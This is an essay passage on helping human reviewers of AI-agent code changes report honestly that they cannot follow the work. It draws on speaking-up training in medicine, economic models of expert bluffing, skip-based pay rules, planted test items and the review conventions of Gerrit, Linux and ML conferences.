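Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, ran a randomised experiment with 71 fully qualified anaesthesiologists from five institutions in Boston. All were attending a mandatory course on handling crises, which included a 50-minute workshop on speaking up. Thirty-five took the workshop before a simulated operation, and 36, the control group, took it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each did something that called for an objection. The researchers watched videos of the operations and found no statistically significant difference in how the two groups spoke up in any of the three events.

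O'Donovan and McAuliffe point out that only 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthesiologist. That person didn't outrank them, so hierarchy can't fully explain why participants stayed silent. In both experiments, participants were also less likely to speak up to the nurse, which O'Donovan and McAuliffe attribute to a lack of appreciation of the nurse's role.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, though its results make a very large one unlikely. If a quarter of untrained people speak up, a trial of this size has only about a one in four chance of detecting a rise to 40%. Raemer and colleagues concluded that education alone was ineffective and suggested combining it with other measures.

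In the debriefing sessions after the simulation, participants mentioned uncertainty about the issue as an obstacle more often than respect for experience or fear of repercussions. If experts who suspect a mistake keep quiet because they aren't sure, reviewers who merely feel lost are even more likely to keep quiet. It might help to have people report uncertainty itself, so that they don't have to wait until they are sure something is wrong. Participants also said that a set form of words and a second opinion helped, so the training may have given them something they valued without changing what they did.

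O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 12 other programmes in healthcare. After one, staff in a simulated resuscitation asked more questions and asserted themselves more than a control group. In another, interns watched videos of senior doctors describing their own early difficulties. Afterwards, the interns felt better about speaking up to seniors but did no better in exercises with simulated patients. In a third, 75% of participants said they were no longer afraid to ask questions, and the number of near misses and serious events that needed investigation fell markedly. As in Edmondson's hospital study, the fall could mean fewer mistakes or fewer reports of them.

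A more recent review by Chen and colleagues, covering 11 studies of assertiveness training for nurses, is more encouraging. AHRQ PSNet's *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (2023), a summary on the agency's patient-safety website, reports a significant improvement in how nurses spoke up, but not in their attitude or confidence. If that is right, people can learn to use a protocol while still feeling nervous about it. The successful programmes had structured content, several teaching methods and enough time, which may partly explain why a single 50-minute workshop did so little.

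Attitudes and behaviour can change separately, so a questionnaire isn't a good test of assertiveness training. *Assertiveness educational interventions for nursing students and nurses* (2023) recommends observing what people do after the training instead of asking what they intend to do. Speaking up also doesn't always help the patient. An earlier review found assertiveness training effective for nurses and medical trainees, but AHRQ PSNet notes that none of the reviewed studies measured its direct effect on clinical outcomes.

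Part of the difficulty may be that most programmes train only the speaker. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* analysed discussions after a simulated patient discharge and concluded that listeners need as much training as speakers. They have to learn to listen to understand, rather than to defend themselves or fix the problem at once. An engineer who answers every question from a confused reviewer with "it passes the tests" could benefit from the same training.

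### How a reviewer differs from a co-pilot

The warning phrases are a poor model for reviewers because they report a hazard in the world, whereas a reviewer has to report their own confusion. A co-pilot can say "We are low on fuel" without looking slow, and anyone can check the claim by looking at the gauge. Nobody else can see that a reviewer is confused. "Say again" and "unable" are better models because they report a limit on what the speaker can do without claiming that anyone has made a mistake.

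A co-pilot is also more likely than a reviewer to know there is something to report. Many confused reviewers don't realize they are confused, so a protocol that begins "if you are confused" will miss them. The trigger for speaking up should be something that happens whether or not the reviewer feels confused, such as failing to predict what the code does in a tricky case.

In other respects, the reviewer is better off. A flight crew has to land before the fuel runs out, but a pull request can usually wait, so the default can be not to merge it. The reviewer can also take time to word a written question clearly, and it leaves a record that the next reviewer can read. Some changes can't wait, however. If the shop is charging customers twice, leaving a repair unmerged may do more harm than merging one that nobody fully understands.

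The analogy is weakest for the required reply. A captain has to make some effort to stop and answer, which is a sign that they have taken the warning seriously. An AI agent can answer any question within seconds, whether or not its answer is right, so requiring a reply would accomplish very little if the agent's reply were enough. The person who started the agent has to answer for the change, and the reviewer needs some way to test the explanation.

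Finally, a reviewer working alone may have nobody to turn to, unlike a co-pilot sitting next to a captain. The last step of the two-challenge rule is to call on a supervisor or another colleague, so a team that wants to use the rule has to name that person in advance.

### A protocol for a reviewer who cannot follow a change

The fixed words, the required reply and the default action all survive the move to code review, with some changes. A team could start with these four steps:

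1. Before approving, the reviewer picks the riskiest part of the change and predicts what it does in one awkward case. If they can't, or if they have been stuck on any part for fifteen minutes, they write "Unable to follow", name the lines and say what they can't work out. They don't have to suggest that anything is wrong.
2. The person who started the agent replies within one working day. They may use the agent's explanation, but must say whether they understand that part of the change themselves. "I don't know either" is an acceptable reply.
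3. The reviewer puts the explanation in their own words and predicts the result of a case that it didn't mention. Somebody runs that case. If the prediction fails, the reviewer writes "Still unable to follow", adds what went wrong, and gets one more reply.
4. If no reply comes, or the second one doesn't settle the matter, the change stays unmerged and goes to a second reviewer whom the team has named in advance. If it can't wait, whoever merges it records which part nobody could follow and sets a date to return to it.

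The fifteen minutes and the working day are guesses, and each team should adjust them.

Suppose a reviewer of the shop's retry code writes, "Unable to follow lines 40 to 58. I can't tell why the code waits thirty seconds before it tries the card again." The engineer who started the agent replies that the delay prevents a double charge by giving the bank time to answer. The reviewer reads this back as "we never charge again until we know what happened to the first charge", and predicts that the customer will still be charged only once if the bank takes forty seconds to answer. They test this with a fake bank, and the customer is charged twice.

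A failed prediction can mean that the reviewer has misunderstood the code or that the code is wrong. Here the code is wrong, and the reviewer found the flaw without suspecting one. If they had accepted the explanation, which sounds sensible, they would have approved the double charge.

Referees of proofs could use the same steps more slowly. "Unable to follow the proof of Lemma 3" is a complete report. Instead of running a case, the referee can work through an example or ask for the doubtful step to be written in Lean. An example that comes out right doesn't prove the lemma, so the third step is weaker for proofs than for code. The referee may therefore have to rely more on the second reader.

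Suppose the team whose reviewers notice their confusion about 200 of 1,000 changes follows these steps. The reviewers report all 200, the replies help them really understand 150, and the other 50 stay unmerged. They would then approve 920 changes, of which 1.9% are flawed, compared with 2.7% if they had silently approved everything they didn't understand. The comparison assumes explanations help as much with flawed changes as with sound ones, which is why the third step includes a test.

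If the team merged the last 50 changes anyway, the flaw rate would be 2.1%. Holding them back removes only two or three flaws and delays about 47 sound changes. The default action probably matters more for its effect on authors. If they could merge without answering, they might deal properly with only 50 of the 200 reports and merge the other 150 changes anyway, raising the flaw rate to 2.5%.

The default action could also discourage reports. A reviewer who knows that a report may delay a colleague's release has a reason not to make one, just as a pilot may avoid a word that leads to paperwork. A report at the first step should therefore require only an answer, and most reports should end at the third step with an ordinary approval.

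Given the results in Boston, explaining the steps in a single workshop is unlikely to be enough. A team could rehearse them on old pull requests, with engineers taking turns asking and replying. Its most senior reviewers could then be the first to use the phrase on real ones. The review page could prompt for each step so nobody has to remember it under pressure. If hardly any reports appear in the first month, the team can use the private check described earlier to find out whether reviewers understood the code or just didn't use the protocol.

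## Incentives for an honest "I do not understand"

A protocol gives confused reviewers the words to use, but many still gain more by clicking "approve". Approving takes a few seconds, and LeadDev's survey suggests that if the change later fails, colleagues will mostly hold the person who requested it accountable. Writing "Unable to follow" may lead to an hour of questions and answers, delay somebody's release, and make the reviewer look slow in front of the team.

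Letting reviewers pass a change to somebody else just by writing "Unable to follow" can turn too few reports into too many. A reviewer with forty changes in the queue on a Friday afternoon would have a reason to write it on all forty, including the ones they could have understood in ten minutes. A report would then no longer be good evidence that the code is hard to follow.

To avoid both problems, the reward for a report has to depend on whether the work really was hard to follow.

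### Why checking the answer does not bring out ignorance

*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) analyses a similar problem among experts who advise governments. In its example, the head of an environmental agency asks a scientist whether a chemical is harmful. The scientist knows the answer only if they are competent enough to find and digest the research, and the research contains the answer.

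A scientist who doesn't know the answer to a question may be incompetent, or the question may be one that nobody could answer. Only competent scientists can tell whether a question is answerable, because they have read the research.

The scientist says "harmful", "harmless" or "I don't know". The agency head sets the regulations and then forms an opinion of the scientist's competence. The scientist cares much more about that opinion than about the regulations. Suppose 80% of scientists are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and 60% of chemicals are harmful. Suppose also that all scientists start out honest, and the agency head knows it. Would one of them gain by starting to bluff?

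If the agency head never checks anything, saying "I don't know" would make a scientist look less competent. Of every 100 scientists, 32 know the answer. The other 68 don't, and 48 of those are competent. Someone who says "I don't know" is therefore 71% likely to be competent, while someone who gives a definite answer seems certain to be.

A scientist who doesn't know whether the chemical is harmful still gains by bluffing, even if the agency head later learns the answer. A guess of "harmful" is right 60% of the time, and the agency head then feels certain that the scientist is competent. The other 40% of the time, the agency head finds out that the scientist was guessing. But a competent scientist facing an unanswerable question can't guess any better than an incompetent one, and has just as much to gain from trying. A wrong guess therefore shows only that the scientist didn't know, which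 puts the chance of competence at 71%, the same as for an honest "I don't know". On average, guessing earns a rating of 88%, compared with 71% for honesty. The exact numbers don't matter, because a guess may improve the scientist's reputation and can't make it any worse than an admission would.

This argument depends on the agency head judging wrong guesses fairly. If she took every wrong guess as proof of incompetence, guessing would earn only 60% on average, and honesty would be the better choice. Backus and Little rule this out because she would have no good reason to think that every wrong guess proves incompetence. Real managers may be less fair, so checking answers might frighten some people into honesty, but it would also ruin the reputations of some competent people who guessed wrong.

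### Checking whether anyone could have known

Backus and Little propose *difficulty validation*, in which the agency head finds out whether the question was answerable. The table shows how she would then rate, on average, the competence of a scientist who doesn't know the answer.

| | Says "I don't know" | Bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, but the question is unanswerable | 80% | 0% |
| Incompetent | 48% | 40% |

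If the question turns out to be unanswerable, "I don't know" was the right reply for everybody, so the agency head keeps her original estimate of 80%. A scientist who claimed to know the answer must have been bluffing, so the agency head lowers her estimate to zero. Competent scientists expect this, so they admit they don't know.

If incompetent scientists say "I don't know", there is a 60% chance that the question was unanswerable and they keep a rating of 80%. There is a 40% chance that it was answerable, in which case a competent scientist would have known the answer and their rating falls to zero. The average is 48%. If they bluff, they look competent when the question was answerable and incompetent when it wasn't, for an average of 40%. Saying "I don't know" gives a slightly higher average, so incompetent scientists are honest too.

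Let *g* be the share of experts who are competent and *a* the share of questions that are answerable. Incompetent experts are honest when (1 − *a*)*g* ≥ *a*, which simplifies to *a* ≤ *g*/(1 + *g*). This result assumes experts care at least slightly about the decision, since otherwise those who know the answer have no reason to reveal it.

Since *g* is less than 1, the threshold is always below one half. In the example, if more than 44% of questions are answerable, some incompetent experts bluff, and above 56% all of them do. Competent experts mostly stay honest throughout. So when most questions are answerable, only competent experts say "I don't know", and saying it is a sign of competence. Making questions easier can lead to worse decisions, because more incompetent experts bluff and the agency head can no longer rely on a definite answer.

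Capable reviewers can probably follow most code changes, which puts code review in this region. Difficulty validation should therefore get good reviewers to report changes that nobody can follow, but it won't do much to get a weak reviewer to admit being lost in a change that others find clear. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) models the second case, where there is always a right answer but only competent experts can find it. Admitting ignorance then reveals incompetence, so experts avoid it. A weak reviewer in that position needs training or private help more than a better incentive.

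### People bluffing in a laboratory

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested a related model on 94 participants. Each ball had an outer shell and a hidden core, both either blue or orange, and came from one of two urns. In one urn, the shell and core always matched; in the other, the shell gave no clue to the core. A reporter saw the shell and reported a colour to an evaluator, who then learned the core's colour and estimated the chance that the ball came from the matching urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, so they wanted to seem well informed.

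Most cores were blue, so a reporter who saw an orange shell could play it safe by claiming it was blue. When eight in ten cores were blue, reporters chose to be truthful only 37% of the time. When six in ten were blue, they chose to be truthful 49% of the time, although honesty would have earned them slightly more, given how the evaluators behaved. About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both conditions, and 30% mostly told the truth in both, even when it cost them money.

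Reporters bluffed even though the evaluators always learned the true colour. That fits Backus and Little's pessimism about checking answers, but the experiment didn't include difficulty validation, so the more hopeful half of their theory still needs testing. Reporters also bluffed more when one colour was more common. Most code changes are sound, so saying "looks good to me" without understanding a change is an even safer bluff than naming the more common colour.

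### Difficulty validation for code and proofs

In code review, difficulty validation means finding out whether other capable reviewers could follow the change. After the first reviewer has decided, the team gives the change to, say, three other engineers who can't see that decision. Each predicts what the code does in an awkward case, such as when the bank takes forty seconds to reply, and somebody runs the code to check. The team shouldn't just ask the engineers whether they understood the change, because they have reputations too and may bluff.

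If most of them fail, the change was hard to follow as written. A reviewer who reported being confused gets credit, perhaps public thanks or a line in their performance review. A reviewer who approved it has to explain how it works. Some will be able to, and they deserve credit too.

It is hard to reward reviewers for being right, because a flaw in merged code may not show up for years, if ever, so the team may never learn whether an approval was correct. But it can find out within a week whether three engineers could follow the change. Similarly, Backus and Little point out that an unanswerable question may still have an answer. An election, for example, has a winner even if nobody could have predicted who it would be.

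Three engineers are better than one, because a single capable reader might perform unusually badly that day. Suppose a capable engineer fails on 10% of clear changes and succeeds on 20% of obscure ones. If the engineers' mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three misjudges about 3% of clear changes and 10% of obscure ones.

The team has to check approvals as well as reports, since reviewers who bluff do so by approving. It can't check everything, but a small sample may not be enough. With the numbers from the chemical example, incompetent experts would be honest only if the agency head checked at least 79% of questions. For competent experts, 27% would be enough as long as the others were honest, because a competent expert who bluffs about an unanswerable question is sure to fail a check. Real teams may need fewer checks, because colleagues who discover one bluff will probably also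 trust that reviewer's other approvals less.

Backus and Little suggest an easier version, which is to ask experts whether the evidence on a question is solid instead of asking for the answer. A review team could ask, "Could a capable colleague follow this change as written?" In an earlier working paper with the same title, Backus and Little (2018) note that referees of empirical economics papers usually ask whether the data could reveal the answer, rather than whether the answer is right. They also suggest having experts manage other experts, because a manager who can't read the code can't tell a hard change from an easy one.

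Reviewers who know they may be checked still can't report confusion they haven't noticed, but a check can show them afterwards what they missed.

### Paying people to skip

*Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) studies how to pay people so that they are honest about what they don't know. Its setting is crowd work, in which people do small online tasks for a few cents, such as identifying the breed of a dog in a photograph. Employers usually pay per task, so workers guess when they aren't sure.

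Shah and Zhou added an "I'm not sure" button and hid some questions with known answers among the rest. The worker's bonus starts at a small sum and depends only on these hidden questions:

- A correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*.
- A skip multiplies it by 1, which leaves it unchanged.
- A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.

Here *T* is how sure the employer wants workers to be before they answer. A worker who is *p* sure of an answer can expect it to multiply the bonus by *p*/*T*, while skipping leaves the bonus unchanged. So answering raises the expected bonus only if *p* is greater than *T*.

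Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure that a change is sound. If *T* is 0.5, a correct answer doubles the bonus, and answering multiplies it by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average, so the reviewer should answer. If *T* is 0.9, answering multiplies it by only 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so the reviewer should skip.

The rule is easy to explain to workers. With three hidden questions and *T* at 0.5, the bonus might start at 10 cents and double with each correct answer, up to 80 cents, but a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

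A gentler rule than Shah and Zhou's would also reward honest skipping. The employer could divide the 80 cents equally among the three questions and pay the full share for a correct answer, half for a skip and nothing for a mistake. But then somebody who answered yes-or-no questions at random would earn 40 cents on average, and so would somebody who skipped everything. Under Shah and Zhou's rule, each would earn only 10 cents.

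Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only rule that both rewards honest skipping and pays the minimum to someone whose every answer is wrong. A worker who is exactly *T* sure of an answer must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so the pay for a skip must equal *T* times the pay for a correct answer plus (1 − *T*) times the pay for a wrong one. If the minimum is zero, a worker who gets one question wrong and skips another earns nothing, because their only answer was wrong. Their possible earnings from answering the second question must therefore also average zero. Pay can't be negative, so they would earn nothing even if the second answer were right. The same reasoning extends to any number of questions, so a worker who makes one mistake always loses the whole bonus.

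### What happened when workers could skip

Shah and Zhou tested the rule in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work. The tasks included recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, reading licence plates and transcribing speech. In each task, 35 workers earned a fixed amount per correct answer on the hidden questions, 35 used the skip rule, and 35 used a version that also asked how sure they were.

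The workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and in most tasks they were paid about the same or less in total. People who skip the questions they find hard should make fewer errors on the rest, so the more important comparison is how accurate the employer's results are after combining several workers' answers. Shah and Zhou tested this in the five multiple-choice tasks by taking majority votes among 3 to 11 workers. The skip rule gave fewer wrong results in most cases, often half as many or fewer.

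Shah and Zhou call these experiments preliminary, and they didn't expect workers to respond precisely to a payment rule they had just learned. The experiments also introduced the button and the rule together, so the improvement could be due mostly to the button. That would help review teams, because they could add an "I can't follow this" option much more easily than they could change how they pay engineers.

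### Where the skip rule breaks down in review

The rule rewards reviewers for knowing how likely their answer is to be right, even if they don't understand the work. In the earlier example, 95% of the agents' changes are sound, so a reviewer who has opened none of them can be 95% sure that any given one is fine. Even with *T* at 0.9, approving it unread multiplies the bonus by about 1.06, so the rule would pay for the silent approvals it was meant to prevent.

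One solution is to put flaws in half of the changes with known answers, so that approving a known-answer change unread multiplies the bonus by only about 0.56 on average. Another is to ask a question whose answer a reviewer can't guess from how often changes are sound, such as how many times the shop charges a customer whose bank replies late.

The rule can also encourage over-reporting. Someone who skips every question still earns the starting bonus, which is a share *T*ᴳ of the maximum if there are *G* hidden questions. With three hidden questions, that is an eighth of the maximum when *T* is 0.5 but 73% when *T* is 0.9. A team that wants its reviewers to be very sure would therefore pay a large bonus to reviewers who skip everything. Using twenty hidden questions reduces the 73% to 12%, but someone has to prepare the extra questions.

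If people who skip every question earned nothing, someone unsure of every answer would guess, because only guessing could earn them anything. Shah and Zhou prove that no payment rule can avoid this. A team that wants honest reports from reviewers who are completely lost has to accept that a lazy reviewer can sometimes claim the same reward.

Unlike most people labelling photographs, reviewers can often become much surer by working harder. Suppose an hour of study would raise a reviewer's confidence from 60% to 99%. When *T* is 0.9, they can skip the change and keep their bonus, or study for an hour and increase it by 10% on average. When *T* is 0.5, the same hour raises the expected multiplier from 1.2 to 1.98. A high threshold keeps out uncertain approvals but gives reviewers little reason to try to understand the code.

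A team can discourage lazy reports without punishing honest ones by making sure a report doesn't get the reviewer out of the work. The follow-up steps in the protocol described earlier partly ensure this, and they burden a lazy reviewer more than an honest one, who wants the answer anyway. Difficulty validation also helps, because a report earns credit only if other capable people got stuck too. If they didn't, the reviewer should get an explanation and no penalty, since a penalty would lead reviewers to hide their confusion again.

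### Planted items

Both methods need *planted items*, which are pieces of work whose status the team already knows and which it adds to the review queue to test what reviewers report. These should include changes with bugs and, to test whether reviewers admit confusion, changes that nobody could understand as written.

| Planted change | Good response | What a different response suggests |
|---|---|---|
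| Clear and sound | Approve it | A confusion report suggests over-reporting or a gap in the reviewer's knowledge |
| Clear but flawed | Reject it | An approval suggests that the reviewer missed the flaw |
| Impossible to follow as written | Report confusion | An approval suggests that the reviewer hid their confusion or didn't notice it |

The shop's ledger could supply an item for the last row. Suppose the program writes to disk on every seventh order because of a clause in a contract with the bank, and neither the project nor the pull request mentions the contract. The team gives the change to three of its best engineers for an afternoon each. If none of them can explain why the program writes on every seventh order, the team can use the change as an item. An editor could make a similar item from a proof by deleting the definition of a constant that a key lemma depends on.

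If a reviewer approves such a change, that is stronger evidence that they did not understand the code than if they miss a bug. A careful reviewer who understands most of a change can still miss a bug, but nobody can have understood why the ledger waits for the seventh order. A follow-up conversation can establish whether the reviewer knew they had not understood it.

### What airports do

Airports have used planted items for years. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives two reasons for this. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, because they get used to answering "no". Screeners also hardly ever see a real bomb, so without planted ones they would get almost no feedback on how well they detect bombs. Reviewers of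 AI work have both problems if most changes are sound and flaws are discovered late.

According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener who spots a planted threat learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to attend remedial training. The paper describes training and monitoring as the system's main uses to date. Its experiments test whether planted items also make people better at finding rare targets, and whether people need the feedback to benefit.

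Planted changes won't necessarily make reviewers more honest, even if planted threats do make screeners more alert. Reviewers have to admit to not understanding something and may have good reasons not to, whereas a screener gains nothing by pretending not to see a gun. The nearest equivalent to the missing explanation of the ledger would be a bag too cluttered for anyone to judge. The right response is to open it, which doesn't embarrass the screener.

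Review teams could still copy the immediate feedback. When a reviewer writes "Unable to follow" on the ledger change, the system could reply that three of the team's best engineers couldn't follow it either. The reviewer would then know the report was right and could stop spending time on a change that doesn't matter.

### Fairness to the people tested

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports use planted threats to measure their screeners' performance. Measuring individuals fairly this way is harder than measuring a whole airport. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* reports two studies of what fair individual measurement requires. It recommends pooling enough data for statistical analysis, using a large and representative library of threats, and accounting for how hard each threat is to see.

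A software team will struggle to meet these conditions. Suppose each reviewer gets five impossible changes a year, and that on average one reviewer reports 80% of such changes and another reports half. A manager who ranked the two on a year's results would fail to put the better one ahead about a quarter of the time. Twenty reviewers' combined results on a hundred planted changes would give a fairly good estimate for the team, so it makes sense to use planted changes to measure the team and to use individual results only for private feedback.

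Planted items can also damage trust. A reviewer who spends forty minutes on a change and then learns that a colleague deliberately made it impossible to understand may feel tricked. If they approved it, they may also feel humiliated and become less willing to admit confusion in other reviews. So the team should tell everyone in advance that it uses planted items, roughly how many, and what happens to the results. If 20 of 1,000 changes are planted, for example, reviewers would know that about one in fifty is a test, but not which ones.

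The team should also avoid putting a colleague's name on a planted change, or reviewers may start to suspect that person's real changes. It has to block planted changes from merging, because a planted bug that reached the shop's customers would do more harm than many silent approvals.

### Employees are not crowd workers

Shah and Zhou assume that people try to maximise their average pay. This is reasonable for somebody who does dozens of small tasks a day for a few cents each, because good and bad luck soon even out. It describes salaried engineers poorly. Few would accept an annual bonus that they could lose through a single mistake, and those who did might refuse to approve anything difficult. Shah and Zhou show how to adapt the payments for people who dislike risk, but the employer would need to know how much each engineer dislikes it.

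Backus and Little's model fits employees better, since employees care about how competent they seem. Their working paper quotes Daryl Morey's account of a job interview at the consulting firm McKinsey. His interviewers told him that he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. When he said this was because he *wasn't* certain, they replied that clients were paying five hundred thousand dollars a year, so he had to be sure. A small payment for each "I don't know" would hardly have helped Morey if those answers had lost him the job.

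For employees, the important incentive is how managers respond to an honest report. In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012), Baruch Fischhoff argues that experts who expect to be punished for admitting uncertainty need their employers to stand by them. He recommends personnel policies that reward people for being well calibrated rather than for sounding confident or avoiding the question.

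Managers can reward calibration only if reviewers make statements precise enough to check. Fischhoff describes how the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by calling an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A reviewer's "I have some concerns about this change" is just as vague, but a team can test "I'm 70% sure that the shop charges the customer once if the bank is slow".

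A single prediction is little evidence of a reviewer's calibration, because something with a 30% chance of happening often does happen. Even over fifty predictions made with 70% confidence, a perfectly calibrated reviewer's score will typically be off by about 6 percentage points through luck. Reviewers could keep these scores for themselves, to learn how far to trust their own sense of understanding.

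Backus and Little also suggest giving different experts different incentives. A team could reward its regular reviewers for finding flaws, and pay an outside reviewer a flat fee to say which parts of a change they couldn't follow. Someone who doesn't expect the team to hire them again has little reputation to protect there, but also less reason to work hard.

### When reports become targets

Once managers count confusion reports, reviewers will change how many they file. Reviewers asked for fewer may stay silent when they are confused, as in the earlier example, and those asked for more may claim to be puzzled by clear code. Even a sensible target, such as reports on 5% of changes, will be wrong as soon as the agents' work gets harder or easier.

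Planted items allow a measure that is harder to manipulate. The score is the share of impossible changes that reviewers report minus the share of clear ones that they report. A team that reports eight out of ten impossible changes and one out of ten clear ones scores 0.7. A team that reports everything or nothing scores zero.

Reviewers can still cheat. They may learn to recognise planted changes, for instance because nobody ever asks when those changes will be ready, and review only those carefully. Engineers who check each other's reports for difficulty validation could also agree to fail each other's tests. Choosing the checkers at random and hiding the first reviewer's decision makes this harder. A team could also keep the score out of decisions about pay and promotion, so that few people would bother to cheat.

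## Review forms and interfaces that record confusion

A confused reviewer on GitHub can say so in a comment, but it may be mixed in with remarks about variable names, and nobody has to address it before the merge. A better form would have a field for reviewers to say they don't understand the work, and a rule for what happens when they do. Some systems already let reviewers record an answer between approval and rejection.

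### Votes in Gerrit

Gerrit is a review tool with a five-point vote. According to Gerrit's documentation, *Review Labels*, Android's developers invented the vote to mean "I read the code and it seems reasonably correct".

| Vote | Label | Official meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | "This shall not be merged" | The code is badly broken, and this vote blocks it |
| −1 | "I would prefer this is not merged as is" | The reviewer has doubts but will accept the change if somebody else does |
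| 0 | "No score" | The reviewer hasn't attempted a review, or has only skimmed the code and can't judge it |
| +1 | "Looks good to me, but someone else must approve" | A reviewer without the power to give +2 thinks the code is correct |
| +2 | "Looks good to me, approved" | The same, from somebody with the final say |

A +1 officially means the reviewer lacks the authority to approve the change, though it sounds like an admission of partial understanding. A junior engineer who understands every line can only give +1, while a senior engineer who skimmed the change can give +2. Zero comes closest to "I don't understand", but it doesn't distinguish a reviewer who studied the change for an hour and got lost from one who never opened it.

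### Tags in the Linux kernel

People who review patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can offer a one-line "Reviewed-by" tag that goes into the project's permanent history. The tag commits them to a four-part statement, which appears in full in the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*. Reviewers state that they carried out a technical review. They also state that they told the submitter about any "problems, concerns, or questions" and are "satisfied with the submitter's response". They say they believe the patch is worthwhile and has no known issues that would count against including it, but that they don't guarantee it works.

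The part about questions nearly rules out silent approval. A reviewer who can't work out why some code waits thirty seconds and adds the tag without asking has made a false statement. But the statement does not include "I understood this patch", and a reviewer who hasn't noticed their confusion can make it sincerely because they have no question to pass on.

An "Acked-by" tag is a weaker claim of review than "Reviewed-by". Maintainers who merge patches sometimes turn a colleague's "yep, looks good to me" into an "Acked-by". The developer Wolfram Sang said he used the tag when he approved of the general approach but hadn't gone into the "gory details". *docs* (Ojeda, 2025), a change to the documentation, introduced an optional note after the tag, as in `Acked-by: The Stakeholder # As primary user`. The note can also show which part of a patch the tag covers. In a companion change, Ojeda made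 explicit that someone who gives an "Acked-by" may not have reviewed the patch as thoroughly as a "Reviewed-by" would imply.

The meanings of the "Reviewed-by" and "Acked-by" tags took a long time to settle. *RFC* (Corbet, 2007) proposed the reviewer's statement because developers were already using "Reviewed-by" occasionally but hadn't discussed what it meant. In *Reforming Acked-by*, a 2014 mailing-list thread, one developer called "Acked-by" ambiguous and "Reviewed-by" too much of a barrier for people to use comfortably. Any form that asks for a strong statement may lead reviewers to choose a vaguer one instead. Both tags also express approval, so a reviewer who doesn't understand the change has no tag to give.

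### Confidence scores at conferences

Machine-learning conferences come closer to recording confusion, because their reviewers rate their own confidence as well as the paper. The table shows one common confidence scale beside the lower end of the 2024 scale from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (Wu, Xi and Zhang, 2025) reproduces the first, and *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) gives the second.

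| Score | Common scale | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "an educated guess" | "unable to assess this paper", and has alerted the area chairs |
| 2 | "quite likely that the reviewer did not understand central parts of the paper" | "quite likely that you did not understand the central parts" |
| 3 | "fairly confident that the evaluation is correct" | "fairly confident", but may not have understood some parts |
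| 4 | "confident but not absolutely certain" | |
| 5 | "absolutely certain", and very familiar with the literature | |

The ICLR wording for a score of 1 is close to a confusion report with a required follow-up, because the reviewer must have asked the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, to find another reviewer. A score of 2 is stranger, because the reviewer is willing to defend a verdict on a paper whose central parts they probably didn't understand, and the verdict still counts. The Conference on Robot Learning tells reviewers to set the score honestly so that the area chair knows how to weigh the review (CoRL's *instruction for reviewers*).

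Wu and colleagues examined about 34,000 reviews from ICLR and several language-processing conferences to see whether reviewers' confidence scores matched what they wrote. The average score was 3.74, and no conference averaged below 3.6. Reviews with a score of 1 averaged 239 words, and those with a score of 5 averaged 511. Reviewers with low scores were more likely to express doubts about a paper's clarity than about its soundness.

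Wu and colleagues conclude that reviewers' confidence scores are consistent with the text of their reviews and so fairly reliable. The figures on hedging don't support this very well. Reviewers with a score of 1 hedged about 2 sentences out of 12, and those with a score of 5 hedged about 5 out of 27, which is roughly the same rate. More importantly, scores can be consistent with the text and still be inaccurate, because a reviewer who wrongly believes they understood a paper will write a long, assured review and give their confidence as 5.

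Higher confidence was also associated with rejection. Similarly, in the experiment by Inglis and colleagues, mathematicians who rejected an argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This association doesn't show that the confident reviewers were right. To test that, a conference could plant a known error in some papers and compare how often reviewers with each confidence score found it.

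### A third verdict

A form could offer "Unable to follow" beside "Approve" and "Reject", so that reviewers who notice they are confused have an accepted way to record it. This may also make them a little less worried about how admitting confusion looks, since a standard button suggests that the team expects people to use it. The best evidence is indirect. In Shah and Zhou's study, crowd workers made fewer errors when they had an "I'm not sure" button, but the researchers changed the payment rule at the same time.

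A single button for reporting confusion would not show whether the code is obscure or the reviewer doesn't know that part of the system. CCN, a computational neuroscience conference, has reviewers rate a paper's clarity, where the lowest score means "difficult to understand even for experts in the subfield", and then separately rate their own expertise. A code review form could do the same with "This change is hard to follow", which the author has to deal with, and "I don't know this area well enough", which calls for another reviewer. Some reviewers will blame the code to protect their pride, but the team will find out if capable colleagues can follow it easily.

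### Marks on parts of a change

A reviewer who understands 500 lines out of 600 can't express that with a single vote. Partial understanding is common. Most respondents to LeadDev's survey said they understood the intent of AI changes but not every detail. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 55% found large or multi-file changes by agents difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce.

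*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that divides a change into parts. The researchers, who work at Lund University and the programming-tools company JetBrains, asked 17 practitioners what made AI changes hard to review. Seven of the practitioners returned to sketch a better tool. In the resulting prototype, the reviewer reads an overview, then goes through the files with the help of risk ratings and an AI "judge", and finally reviews "chunks", which are the smallest sets of edits that can be applied together without breaking the program or its tests.

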